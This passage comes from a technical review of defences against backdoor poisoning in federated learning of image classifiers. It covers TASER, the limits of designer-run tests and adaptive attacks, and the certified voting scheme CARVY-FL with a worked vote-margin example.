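This requirement is harder to meet in some systems than in others. In the experiments with 20 clients, 2,000 images were slightly fewer than one client held. If 100 clients split CIFAR-10 evenly, 2,000 images would be four times each client's share. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the images could come from a trusted client, public data or volunteers. A group of hospitals could probably agree on a shared set of labelled scans, but a company that uses federated learning because it isn't allowed to see its users' photographs may have nothing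 suitable.

The images must also resemble the clients' data as a whole. If none of the images show deer, fine-tuning could weaken what the model learned about deer from the few clients who photograph them. If volunteers supply the images, the attacker can contribute some too.

Huang and Yang's TASER works without a central dataset. Each drone splits its gradients into frequencies, uses its own images to decide which frequencies matter for the ordinary task, and exchanges only those with its neighbours. This should leave out much of the backdoor. Huang and Yang report an ASR below 20% and an accuracy loss under 5%, so TASER also weakens backdoors without reliably removing them.

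### Defences tested by the people who designed them

MARS, FedMAST, FedSurrogate and the combination with fine-tuning each did best in their own designers' tests, as new defences usually do. Comparing them with one another would be more informative, but this has hardly been done. FedMAST and FedSurrogate both appeared after MARS, yet neither paper's experiments include MARS. BackdoorIndicator's failures against CerP and 3DFed were found only when another team tested it.

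The people who design a defence usually also design the adaptive attack that tests it, and they have little reason to look for the strongest one. Wan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a test in which the first version of their defence failed. But they called the attack "straightforward", and although their fix stopped it, nobody has shown that the fix would stop a new one. FLAME also stopped almost every attack in its original tests, which predate 3DFed.

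These adaptive attackers may know more than real ones would, which is a fair reason not to treat Fenaux and colleagues' results for Krum or FLAME alone as a forecast. Fenaux and colleagues reply that designers of encryption also assume the strongest attacker, because a system that survives one will survive weaker ones too. That argument supports using such tests to show that a defence is safe, but not to show that a defence which fails them is useless in practice.

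### Voting, with a guarantee against any attack

One way to end the cycle of attack and defence is to prove a limit on malicious clients' influence that holds whatever they send. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) builds on FLCert, an earlier method that does this by voting. The server divides the clients into separate groups, and each group trains its own model. The system then gives an image the label that the most models choose. Each client belongs to only one group, so a malicious client can corrupt at most one vote.

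Suppose that 20 models classify a picture of a handwritten 3. Fifteen vote for 3, three for 8 and two for 5. Each malicious client can at worst turn one vote for 3 into a vote for 8, which reduces the lead by two. Six malicious clients in different groups would produce a tie at nine votes each, which the rule settles in favour of the smaller digit, so the answer is still 3. A seventh would change it. In general, the answer is safe from $m$ malicious clients if

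$$\text{votes for the correct label}-\text{votes for the runner-up}\;\ge\;2m ,$$

with the lead counted as one lower if a tie would go to the runner-up. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition.

This guarantee applies to single images, unlike the Byzantine guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean. The server doesn't have to recognise poisoned updates, so camouflage doesn't help the attacker. But certified accuracy is usually measured on ordinary test images. To bound a backdoor's success, researchers would have to count the votes on images that carry the trigger. A small arbitrary patch would probably change few votes from honestly trained models, but an optimised trigger can mislead even a clean model, and a proof about training doesn't rule that out.

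Nakada and colleagues improve how the server forms the groups. If it assigns clients at random and their data differ, some groups may lack whole classes. CARVY-FL uses each client's initial update to estimate what kind of data it holds, then groups clients of different kinds together. In the MNIST experiment with 50 images per client, each of the 100 clients held only two of the ten digits. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with up to two under random grouping. With a single shared model, certified accuracy falls to nearly zero with one malicious client, since there is only one vote to corrupt.

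The better grouping weakens the guarantee somewhat. Random grouping depends only on clients' identity numbers, so a malicious client can't affect the other groups. CARVY-FL groups clients by what they send, so a dishonest update could in principle move honest clients into different groups and change more than one vote, which the proof doesn't allow for. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can influence their own placement. They also found that CARVY-FL sometimes did worse than random grouping against ten or eleven attackers, who could occupy half of the 20 groups.

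Voting also requires the system to store 20 models and run all of them on every image, which for a ResNet-18 means about 220 million weights instead of 11 million. Each model learns from only five clients, and adding groups gives more votes but weaker models. In Nakada and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy was best at 20 groups and dropped sharply at 50.

The experiments used only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images that a simple network can learn to classify from a few hundred examples. If 100 clients shared CIFAR-10 equally, each group of five would have only 2,500 photographs to train on. The individual models would be much less accurate, so their votes would be more divided and the system could guarantee fewer of its answers.
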